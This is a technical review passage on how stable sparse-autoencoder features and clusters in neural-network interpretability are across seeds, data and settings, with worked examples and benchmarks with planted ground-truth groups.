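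Repeating only one step can make a result look more certain than it is. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, trained five SAEs with different seeds on a tiny language model and measured how much their features disagreed on two sets of stories. The disagreement was 0.026 higher for stories about family than about animals. When they treated only the choice of stories as uncertain, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.023 to 0.030. When they treated the SAE seeds as uncertain, it ran from 0.016 to 0.037, about three times as wide. In three larger models, with ten SAE seeds each, the intervals included zero.

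### Matching the features of two SAEs

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. Researchers who compare two SAEs therefore have to pair up their features first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every feature of the first SAE and every feature of the second. Do this once for the decoder directions, which rebuild the activations, and once for the encoder directions, which determine when a feature fires.
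2. For each set of cosines, find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total, $\sum_i \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})$. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
3. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

A feature's partner is not always its nearest neighbour. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while feature A2 has a cosine of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both are closest to B1, but the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 because those cosines add up to 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the alternative. Paulo and Belrose found that most features have the same partner whether they are matched by the algorithm or by nearest neighbour.

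The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. The activations in the main experiment have 768 dimensions. Among 32,768 random directions in that space, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.

That experiment used SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in the seed for their starting weights. Two of them shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,072 features on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

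Features without a match can still have clear meanings. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the second SAE fired on letters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature would reappear with a new seed.

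Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public collection, Gemma Scope, started from the same seed. Li and colleagues found their "lobes" in an SAE from this collection. If lobes at other layers of the model looked similar, the shared starting weights might partly explain why.

### What a match rate depends on

A match rate of 75% between two SAEs is ambiguous. Each feature might have a 75% chance of reappearing in a new SAE, or three quarters of the features might always reappear and the rest never. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) could distinguish these cases because they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and its own starting weights. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that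 feature's own. On average, about 75% did. This is higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the two figures come from different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match.

About 52% of the features returned in at least 95% of the SAEs, and they call these features stable. About 10% returned in at most 5%, and they call these unstable. The remaining features were in between. The proportions varied with the type of SAE:

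| Type of SAE | Average active features per token | Share of variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned firing threshold for each feature | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

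The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. This trade-off is not strict, since JumpReLU reconstructed them as well as the last TopK SAE did, with a third as many unstable features. A high match rate may therefore depend as much on the choice of SAE as on the network.

Longer training helps up to a point. In the TopK SAEs, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) studied shorter training on Gemma-2-2b, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens at once.

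| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: both cosines also above 0.7 | ReLU: same partner in both pairings | ReLU: both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on little data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not indicate that the features have stabilized.

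These match rates may be higher than with new seeds. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs from the ReLU SAEs, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the starting weights were independent, each of these matches would have at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of occurring. The SAEs therefore probably shared their starting weights, in which case the comparison isolates the effect of the training data. A shared start could also explain why most features had the same partner in both pairings even when their directions were far apart.

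Training SAEs on entirely different text lowers the match rate, but not to zero. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. As a baseline, the researchers fitted principal components, the main axes of variation, to the same collections. Pairs of these component sets shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections does not fully explain the overlap between the SAEs.

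Very small SAEs can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences a model writes while it reasons. They retrained it five times and applied the 0.7 rule to all ten pairs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, with a mean cosine of 0.886. Each feature covers a broad kind of sentence, so it works much like a cluster centre. They ran this test for one of their nine models.

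Match rates can also separate trained from untrained networks when explanation scores do not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that, at a wide range of cosine thresholds, hardly any features were stable. Language models still wrote high-scoring explanations for the features, which fits the results of Heap and colleagues.

### Unstable features that form stable groups

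A group of features can return even if none of its members does. Suppose three features of one SAE point along the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Three features of another SAE point along

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

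These directions are also perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space. But no cosine between the two sets is above 0.67, so no feature matches at a threshold of 0.7, though all three match at 0.65. If a clustering algorithm groups the three features in each SAE, it has found the same cluster with different members.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in SAEs trained on artificial data. They generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions besides the original 20 can reconstruct the same points in the plane.

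The unstable features of GPT-2 showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Their directions filled about 60% of the available dimensions, against 80% for the stable features. The main axes of one SAE's unstable features also described the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as those SAEs' own axes did. But 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is about 460, and any 460 dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of random directions. The unstable features therefore share a broad region of the space, which is a much weaker result than small clusters that reappear in other SAEs.

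Unstable features also affect the network's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing some of the stable features harmed its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less often, and 39% of their explanations mentioned parts of words, compared with 11% for stable features. Suvorikova and colleagues weighted features by the strength of their activations and compared SAEs in six cases. The weakest features, with 10% of the total activation energy, still accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement. A match rate counts all features equally, so rare and weak features can lower it a great deal.

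*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found evidence for shared structure in the connections between features. The study measured how strongly each SAE feature at one layer of Pythia-70M affects each feature at the next layer, and tried to rebuild this map from SAEs with other seeds. Matching features one-to-one recovered 22% of the map, while matching each feature to a combination of a few features from the other SAE recovered 57%. Random combinations of the same size did worse for every pair of SAEs.

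The same study's results suggest that clusters based on counts of which features fire together could differ between SAEs even if the underlying structure is the same. A TopK SAE keeps its strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change can switch off a feature near the cutoff. Combinations of one SAE's features recovered 85% of the connections between the other SAE's active features when they could include any feature, but only 47% when they were limited to active ones. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff, which these counts ignore.

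### Direct tests of cluster stability

*Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2025) tested clusters directly, which matching features does not do, in networks that predict how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to images. For each of 54,569 mouse neurons, the network learns a list of weights, called an embedding, that describes what the neuron responds to. Every retrained network models the same mouse neurons, so researchers can compare the groupings with the ARI. The hidden neurons of two artificial networks have no such correspondence.

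Nellen and colleagues grouped the embeddings with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds and assigns each item to the most likely one. Like k-means, it starts from a random position and can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. They first changed only the mixture model's seed, keeping one network's embeddings fixed, and found that the groupings became extremely sensitive to the seed as the number of clusters grew. They then retrained the network with three seeds, keeping the mixture model's seed fixed. Beyond 25 clusters, the groupings agreed even less than when only the mixture model's seed changed.

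They also developed DECEMber, which rewards a network during training for clustering its embeddings. It roughly doubled the ARI between retrained networks. When they made the reward stronger, t-SNE plots showed more clearly separated groups, but the network predicted the neurons' responses less well and the ARI stopped rising. The stronger reward had apparently created these groups by erasing real differences between neurons.

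Clusters can also be stable without matching known classes. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeated many analyses of tabular data 100 times each, with different random subsets or added noise. For one dataset of 445 breast cancer samples in five known classes, they reduced the data to fewer dimensions, clustered the samples and compared the clusters with the classes. The accuracy was 0 for every method, yet the clusters agreed moderately well from one repetition to the next. The algorithms may have found some other real division of the samples.

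The choice of algorithm mattered too. Different clustering methods applied to the same data typically agreed with an ARI of around 0.5. Even k-means and k-means++, a version that picks its starting points more carefully, agreed with an ARI of 0.81. No method was the most stable on every dataset, so a researcher cannot rely on an algorithm's general reputation.

### Choosing the number of clusters

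Researchers choose the number of clusters in several ways. Filan and colleagues set it to 12 in advance, whereas Venhoff and colleagues tried dictionaries of 5 to 50 features, each feature serving as a category, at six layers in each of nine models. A language model graded every result on whether the categories were easy to recognise, covered all the sentences and differed from each other. The grades kept rising as the number of categories grew, so Venhoff and colleagues looked for an "elbow", where the curve starts to flatten. They found one at 10–20 categories for the models as a group and settled on 5 to 15 for single models.

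Choosing an elbow means judging when extra detail stops being worthwhile, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different point. The stability of the 15-feature SAE doesn't establish that 15 is the right number, since theory shows that clusterings with the wrong number of clusters can be stable. Venhoff and colleagues' retraining test would be more informative if it also covered SAEs with 10 and 20 features.

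Nellen and colleagues tried 5 to 60 clusters, in steps of five, to find the number at which retrained networks agreed best. They expected a clear peak in the ARI if the mouse neurons came in distinct types. They found no peak and concluded that the neurons probably form a continuum. To check the method, they applied DECEMber to cells from a marmoset's retina, where biologists have established distinct types. With four clusters, one for each known type, the ARI between seeds was 0.96. This shows that the method can find real types, although clustering 145 labelled cells with a known number of types is easier than clustering 54,569 neurons with an unknown number.

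### Larger numbers of clusters and feature splitting

Increasing the number of k-means clusters makes them smaller on average, because every item belongs to exactly one. With 90 million texts, 4,096 clusters average about 22,000 texts each, while 131,072 clusters average about 700. SAE features don't have this constraint, since several can fire on the same text. One feature can respond to all music while others respond to jazz or to John Coltrane.

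Peng and colleagues compared k-means clusters with SAE features as they increased the number of each. The broad k-means clusters disappeared, while larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as smaller ones and added many narrow ones. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Features that fired on more texts were more likely to persist.

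Earlier work had emphasised feature splitting, in which several narrow features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature from a smaller one. Peng and colleagues found a clear example among features for the first letters of words. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature fired on at least 88% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24–39% of the others. Three new features fired on most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words instead.

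In still larger SAEs, a single feature again detected words beginning with "a" more reliably. But Peng and colleagues had also allowed the largest SAEs 128 active features per text instead of 32. When they allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the temporary drop in reliability disappeared. A tight limit on active features explains the splitting in this case. If only a few features can fire, one feature for "ab" uses up less of the limit than separate features for "a" and "ab". Comparisons of SAEs of different sizes should therefore also vary the number of active features.

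Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger SAEs and concluded that SAEs diverge as they grow, which seems to conflict with these results. Both findings could hold if large SAEs agree on common features and differ on many of the rare ones. The percentage of shared features can fall while their number rises. In Paulo and Belrose's results, 42% of 32,768 features is about 14,000 and 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000, although the two figures come from different models. Peng and colleagues also started from the features of a small SAE, which tend to be common, and tested whether they still appear in larger SAEs.

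### UMAP and other preprocessing

The steps before clustering can change the result as much as a new seed can. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) clustered the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. They summarised each signal's activations in a layer and ran HDBSCAN on the summaries. With an earlier paper's settings, HDBSCAN left 59–97% of the signals unclustered, and larger samples gave more clusters. When they adjusted the settings to leave out as few signals as possible, nearly all the signals fell into one large cluster.

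Applying UMAP before HDBSCAN usually gave more clusters but also left more signals unclustered. A few combinations of settings placed almost every signal in a cluster, but the same settings did not work at other layers. UMAP had the most extreme effect on raw activations, without the summary step. HDBSCAN alone left every signal unclustered, but it sometimes clustered all of them after UMAP reduced the data to 15 dimensions. Tuononen and colleagues found UMAP's behaviour too erratic to conclude that it was revealing groups that were hard to detect in the original high-dimensional data, and they stopped using it for clustering.

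They still used UMAP for plots, which showed a continuous band instead of separate groups. Position along the band followed the signal-to-noise ratio, which is plausible because conventional receivers also adjust gradually to noise. The evidence for a continuum doesn't depend on the plot alone, since HDBSCAN found one dominant cluster without UMAP and separation scores were close to zero.

Some researchers also repeat UMAP with different settings. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses UMAP plots to follow a small language model through training, dismisses any pattern that is missing at any of its UMAP settings. This rule removes patterns that depend on particular settings, but not distortions that UMAP produces at every setting. To catch those, researchers also need to check the pattern in the original space or run UMAP on samples from a matched Gaussian.

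### A procedure for reporting stability

Suppose a researcher has found five clusters among the features of an SAE, based on which features fire together in 50,000 documents. The following steps would test their stability:

1. **Settings.** Choose the number of clusters, the preprocessing and all thresholds on one part of the documents. Use the rest for the other steps.
2. **Clustering seed.** Run the algorithm 20 times on the same data and average the ARI over all 190 pairs of runs. If the ARI is low but rises when each run includes more restarts, the algorithm was getting stuck.
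3. **Inputs.** Split the documents at random into two halves, cluster the features separately in each half and compute the ARI. Repeat this with ten different splits. Keep each document whole, because passages from one document resemble each other.
4. **SAE.** Train at least five SAEs with different starting weights. Report the match rate at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the ARI for the features that match.
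5. **Network.** If retrained copies of the network are available, train an SAE on each and cluster its features.
6. **Number of clusters and other settings.** Repeat the analysis with three to eight clusters, and with and without any step such as UMAP. Report all the results.

The ARI in step 4 leaves out the features without a match, which are the ones most likely to have moved. A second score avoids this by labelling each passage of text with the cluster that has the largest share of its features firing, as Li and colleagues did for their lobes. Two SAEs then give two groupings of the same passages, which the ARI can compare. This score also works in step 5, where the feature directions of two networks are not comparable.

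An ARI of 0 is too weak a baseline, because the ARI can be far higher even when the data has no clusters. Suppose we draw two samples of 1,000 points from the same bell curve, split each in two with k-means, and use each boundary to sort the same new set of points. The boundaries will typically be about 0.06 standard deviations apart, so the two sortings will disagree on about 2% of the new points, and the average ARI will be about 0.91. With 10,000 points in each sample, it will be about 0.97.

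The researcher should therefore repeat steps 2 and 3 on a matched Gaussian with the same number of items and clusters. For steps 4 and 5, an untrained network is a better baseline because the researcher can run the whole procedure on it, including the SAE. The invented results below show how to read the comparison.

| Repetition | ARI for the real data | ARI for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| New clustering seed | 0.99 | 0.98 (matched Gaussian) |
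| New documents | 0.93 | 0.92 (matched Gaussian) |
| New SAE, compared by passage | 0.70 | 0.65 (untrained network) |
| New network, compared by passage | 0.68 | 0.64 (untrained network) |

These clusters are reproducible, but the first two rows are not evidence of gaps between them, because a single cloud of points would give almost the same agreement between seeds and between samples. The last two rows suggest that much of the agreement comes from the text itself, because networks that have learned nothing group the passages almost as consistently.

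The small differences in the last two rows also need a margin of error. Five SAEs give ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore leave out one SAE at a time and measure how much the average changes.

When an algorithm such as HDBSCAN leaves some items unclustered, researchers also need to report the share left out. If two runs each leave out 90% of the items and the ARI is computed only on items that both runs clustered, the score may describe only 1% of the data. Counting the unclustered items as their own group keeps them in the comparison, but that group can dominate the score if it is large. Reporting the ARI both ways, along with the share of items left out, makes either problem visible.

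## Tests on systems whose true groups are known

Two runs of a clustering method can agree perfectly and both be wrong. To measure errors, researchers need data or a network whose groups they already know, usually because they built the groups in. They run the method without giving it these groups, then count the true groups it found, the true groups it missed and the groups it reported that don't exist.

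### When a returned group counts as correct

Suppose 1,000 images contain four planted groups, A to D, of 50 images each, and a clustering method returns five groups.

| Returned group | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 images from A and 5 from outside the planted groups |
| 2 | 25 images from B |
| 3 | The other 25 images from B |
| 4 | All 50 images from C and all 50 from D |
| 5 | 40 images from outside the planted groups |

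Suppose a returned group matches a true group when at least 80% of its images come from that true group and it contains at least 80% of that true group's images. By this rule, the method found only A of the four true groups. If several returned groups can together cover a true group, it also found B. It missed C and D under both rules, although it separated their images from all the others. Group 5 is spurious, and a strict count of spurious groups would also include group 4, because neither C nor D makes up 80% of it.

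*GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a method for finding a vision model's errors, notes that true and returned groups often split or merge, so the share of true groups found depends on the matching rule. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) lets several returned groups jointly cover one true group. Its discovery rate is the share of true groups covered, and its false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no true group. Researchers can compute the false discovery rate only if they know every true group, because a returned group that matches no known group might be a real one that nobody has labelled.

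### Groups of inputs on which a model fails

A model with high overall accuracy can still fail on a particular kind of input. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss patients who don't yet have one. Researchers try to find such groups of inputs, called slices, by clustering inputs together with the model's errors.

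Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test has a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model does badly. They created the slices in three ways:

- **Rare slices.** One subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlation slices.** The correct answer correlates with something else in the input, as with the chest drains, and the model may rely on that instead.
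- **Noisy label slices.** Up to 30% of the training labels in one subclass are wrong.

Their own method, Domino, uses a network trained on pairs of inputs and text, such as CLIP, to convert each input into a list of numbers. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these numbers, the true classes and the model's predictions. In 2022, Domino identified only 36% of the slices and earlier methods at most 23%, even though each test contained a group that people could recognise and on which the model failed.

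Some of those misses may be unfair, because a trained model can also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of these real weaknesses is scored as wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the known slice were random. With these models, Domino's precision-at-10 on photographs, the share of a returned group's ten strongest members that belong to the true slice, averaged 0.57. The score fell to about 0.34 when they replaced CLIP with an untrained image network, so random weights preserved much of the grouping in the images.

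The tested model's own activations were a poor basis for finding its errors. With trained models, using CLIP instead did nearly 15 points better. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on chest drains represents them, while a model that fails on a rare subclass may not represent that subclass at all. On correlation slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that sorted inputs by their true and predicted classes, without any clustering.

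Precision-at-10 is a lenient score. If a slice has 500 images and the ten strongest members of a returned group all belong to it, the score is a perfect 1, even if the group misses the other 490. Invented groups don't lower the score, because only the best match for each true slice counts. Returning more groups can even raise the score by chance. If a slice makes up 5% of the data, the ten strongest members of a random group will contain 0.5 slice images on average, but the best of 20 random groups will contain about 2, for a score of 0.2.

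*CB-SLICE* (2026), a successor, adds a score for the share of the true slice that falls into the matched group, which would reveal the 490 missing images. For k-means, Domino and two other methods, it sets the number of groups to whichever number from 2 to 20 gives the highest silhouette score, so these methods always return at least two groups, even when there are none to find.

Other successors use the same kind of test. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports higher precision than competing methods on all three kinds of slice in dcbench, a public collection of 886 tests. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups inputs by how training examples affect the model's predictions on them. It uses dcbench and SpotCheck, the benchmark behind the discovery rates above. In SpotCheck, a network has to detect a square in simple artificial images, and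 the researchers control which combinations of background, colour and other objects make it fail.

In SpotCheck, existing methods struggled when a model had several such blindspots. A new method, PlaneSpot, was better at finding true blindspots and at avoiding false ones. PlaneSpot clusters a two-dimensional projection of the network's last layer. Projections can create false clusters, as UMAP does, but when the true groups are known, researchers can measure whether a particular projection helps or harms.

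Outside a benchmark, the true groups are unknown. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) calibrates reports of failing groups against decoys. It accepts candidate groups from methods such as Domino only if the step that uses the model's errors to propose a group is separate from the step that validates it. Without that separation, a method would search for groups with many errors and then test whether they have many errors, which is the circular test described earlier. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) used human participants to study a separate question, whether people can make use of such groups.

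### Gradient clusters and a power law

Inputs can also be clustered to find out what a model has learned. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, did this to test a theory of why language models improve smoothly as they grow. The theory divides a model's knowledge into separate skills, or quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. Larger models learn more skills, starting with the most useful. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a model with the first $n$ skills has a prediction error of

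$$L_n \approx L_\infty + C\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that remains after learning every skill and $C$ is a constant. The improvement is smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

In the Pythia models, error fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $\alpha$ is also 0.083, and a log-log plot of skill frequency against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues hoped to see this slope in the cluster sizes.

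They used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights apart from its embeddings, and selected 10,000 tokens that it predicted with at least 90% probability. They left out many tokens that the model could have predicted by copying an earlier passage, because these were common and hard to cluster. For each remaining token, they computed the gradient of the error with respect to the weights and scaled it to length 1. The similarity of two tokens with scaled gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ was

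$$1 - \frac{\arccos(g_i \cdot g_j)}{\pi},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. Spectral clustering then divided the tokens into 400 clusters.

Many clusters had a recognisable theme. One contained predictions of different numbers that each continued a numbered sequence. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, but Michaud and colleagues read through these and judged that the predictions usually also shared a reason. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of predicting "time" after "Once upon a", which is a real regularity but could be found by counting phrases.

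They didn't know the right number of clusters, so they repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters and plotted the cluster sizes for each. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the outer edge of all these curves together had a slope of −1.24.

To see how far to trust this number, they ran the method on two systems with known slopes.

| System | True slope | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
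| Network trained on 500 artificial subtasks | −1.4 | About −1.1 |
| Random points in 1,000 artificial groups | From −0.8 to −1.5 | Off by about 0.2 |
| Pythia | Unknown (−1.08 in theory) | −1.24 |

In the artificial subtasks, the input is a string of bits. One part selects a subtask, and the subtask is to determine whether three particular bits in the other part contain an odd or even number of ones. Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 inputs that the trained network had solved. Gradients were on average more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, but the estimated slope was wrong by 0.3.

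Each artificial group is a set of points scattered with Gaussian noise around a random centre, with no network involved. Michaud and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and the amount of noise. Some of Pythia's curves sagged in the middle and dropped sharply at the end, unlike a clean power law. The artificial curves had the same shape with 1,000 dimensions and noise twice as large as the spread of the centres. Clustering can therefore distort a true power law into the shape seen in Pythia.

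The set-up makes recovery hard. With that much noise, two points from the same group have an average cosine of only 0.2. The toy model defines similarity as one plus the cosine, so similarity is about 1.2 within a group and 1.0 between unrelated points. Every point therefore has substantial links to every other. Many groups are also tiny. When the true slope is −1, the largest group has 1,000 points and half of the groups have just one, so no algorithm could recover those as clusters.

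Michaud and colleagues conclude that the slope for Pythia is uncertain by at least 0.2, which makes −1.24 compatible with the predicted −1.08. But this margin is large compared with $\alpha$, the quantity of interest. The slope is $-(\alpha+1)$, so a range of −1.04 to −1.44 means that $\alpha$ could be between 0.04 and 0.44. In the theory, making a model ten times larger would remove 9% of its avoidable error if $\alpha$ is 0.04 and 64% if it is 0.44. In the test on artificial subtasks, the estimated slope was too shallow. If the same bias affected Pythia, its true slope would be near −1.5, further from the prediction.

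Both test systems contain separate groups by design, so the tests show how badly the method measures the sizes of real groups, but not what it returns when skills have no sharp boundaries between them. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. For most tokens they inspected, predictions improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump.

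### Forty-eight known manifolds

Some concepts vary continuously, such as temperature along a line or the days of the week around a circle. A language model may represent these concepts as curves or surfaces, called manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) planted 48 manifolds in artificial activations to test how an SAE handles them.

The training data came from 48 shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Every shape was rescaled to the same average size and placed at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training inputs is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, with almost no noise. The TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on these inputs had 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25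 of them to be active per input.

The paper distinguishes three ways features can represent a shape. Two features are positively coupled if they tend to fire together and negatively coupled if they tend to exclude each other.

| State | What the features do | Coupling within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small fixed group, about as large as the number of dimensions the shape occupies, reconstructs the whole shape | Positive |
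| Shattering | Many features each cover a separate piece | Negative |
| Dilution | Many features cover overlapping pieces, several at a time | Mixed |

Capture was best at about four active features per input. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features and each shape broke into pieces. With more, many redundant features fired at every point. The evidence for a decline below four is weak, because three was the only lower setting tested.

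Even the best setting cannot have captured most shapes completely. A circle occupies two dimensions and a sphere three, and the eight types of shape average about 2.6. Capturing four shapes at once therefore takes ten or eleven active features, so an SAE limited to four has too few. The scoring is also strict, because SAE activations are not negative. Two features can therefore account for at most 75% of the variance of a circle centred on zero, while three evenly spaced features can reconstruct all of it. However, Bhalla and colleagues also scored groups with up to two extra features.

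### Regrouping the pieces of a manifold

When an SAE has split a shape across several features, researchers can try to regroup them by clustering. Clustering by similar direction works poorly, because features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Ordinary correlation also has trouble. Suppose four features each cover a quarter of one circle, each fires on 1 input in 48, and no two fire together. The phi coefficient for each pair is only −0.02, which is hard to tell from zero, because rare features seldom coincide anyway. But in a million inputs, two independent features this rare would fire together about 434 times, so a count of zero is strong evidence of a link.

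Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature $i$ has a value $s_i$ of 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a pattern's probability is

$$\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link between two features after allowing for all the others, and is strongly negative for features that exclude each other. The Louvain algorithm then groups features by the absolute size of their couplings, so it can put the four quarters of the circle in one group. A final check keeps a group only if its activations vary mainly in a few dimensions.

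The couplings formed blocks that matched the planted shapes, and decoding each group of features recovered all eight types of shape. The blocks were cleanest with about 8 to 16 active features, close to the ten or eleven needed for four shapes. Grouping therefore worked at settings where capture was already declining. The paper presents these results as plots and doesn't report how many of the 48 shapes the method found or missed, or how many false ones it reported.

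Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and checked them against concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. The SAEs needed many more features to represent a shape than the shape has dimensions, which places them in the diluted state. The researchers compared ways of grouping features in a small test of nine features, the top three for each of three concepts. Ising couplings and the probability of firing together separated the concepts most clearly, while feature directions and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The full procedure also recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and produced a new group that seems to track measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Nobody can compute a false discovery rate for these groups, because the complete list of manifolds in Llama is unknown, and the researchers describe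 regrouping as unreliable when features mix several roles.

### Planted features with families

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted single directions on a much larger scale. Its artificial activations have 768 dimensions and contain 16,384 features, of which about 34 are active at a time. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent never fire together. Features across the whole set are also weakly correlated.

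The best SAEs detected their matching features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of true cases found. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better but detected individual features slightly worse, because they tended to merge correlated features into one. Clustering the SAE features afterwards cannot separate true features that have already been merged.

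The recommended SAEs have 4,096 features, so at least three quarters of the true features cannot have their own SAE feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect language models to have more true features than any SAE.

Their benchmark scores single features, but researchers could also use its 128 family trees as known groups by clustering an SAE's features and comparing the result with the trees. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supplies useful controls for such a test: a perfect SAE, built from the first 4,096 true features, and damaged ones with random weights or shuffled directions. If a clustering algorithm missed a family even with the perfect SAE, the algorithm would be at fault, whereas finding the families with a damaged SAE would mean that the score was too easy to satisfy.

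SAEs can also suggest parent–child relationships that were not built into the data. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial concepts that formed partly overlapping clusters of points on a plane, none of which was a subcategory of another. For each concept, they took all the features that fired on every training example and marked the region where those features fired together. The regions of concepts near the centre covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the outer neighbours' regions covered 70–73% of the inner concepts. The inner concepts therefore looked like parents of the outer ones, only because of where the points lay.

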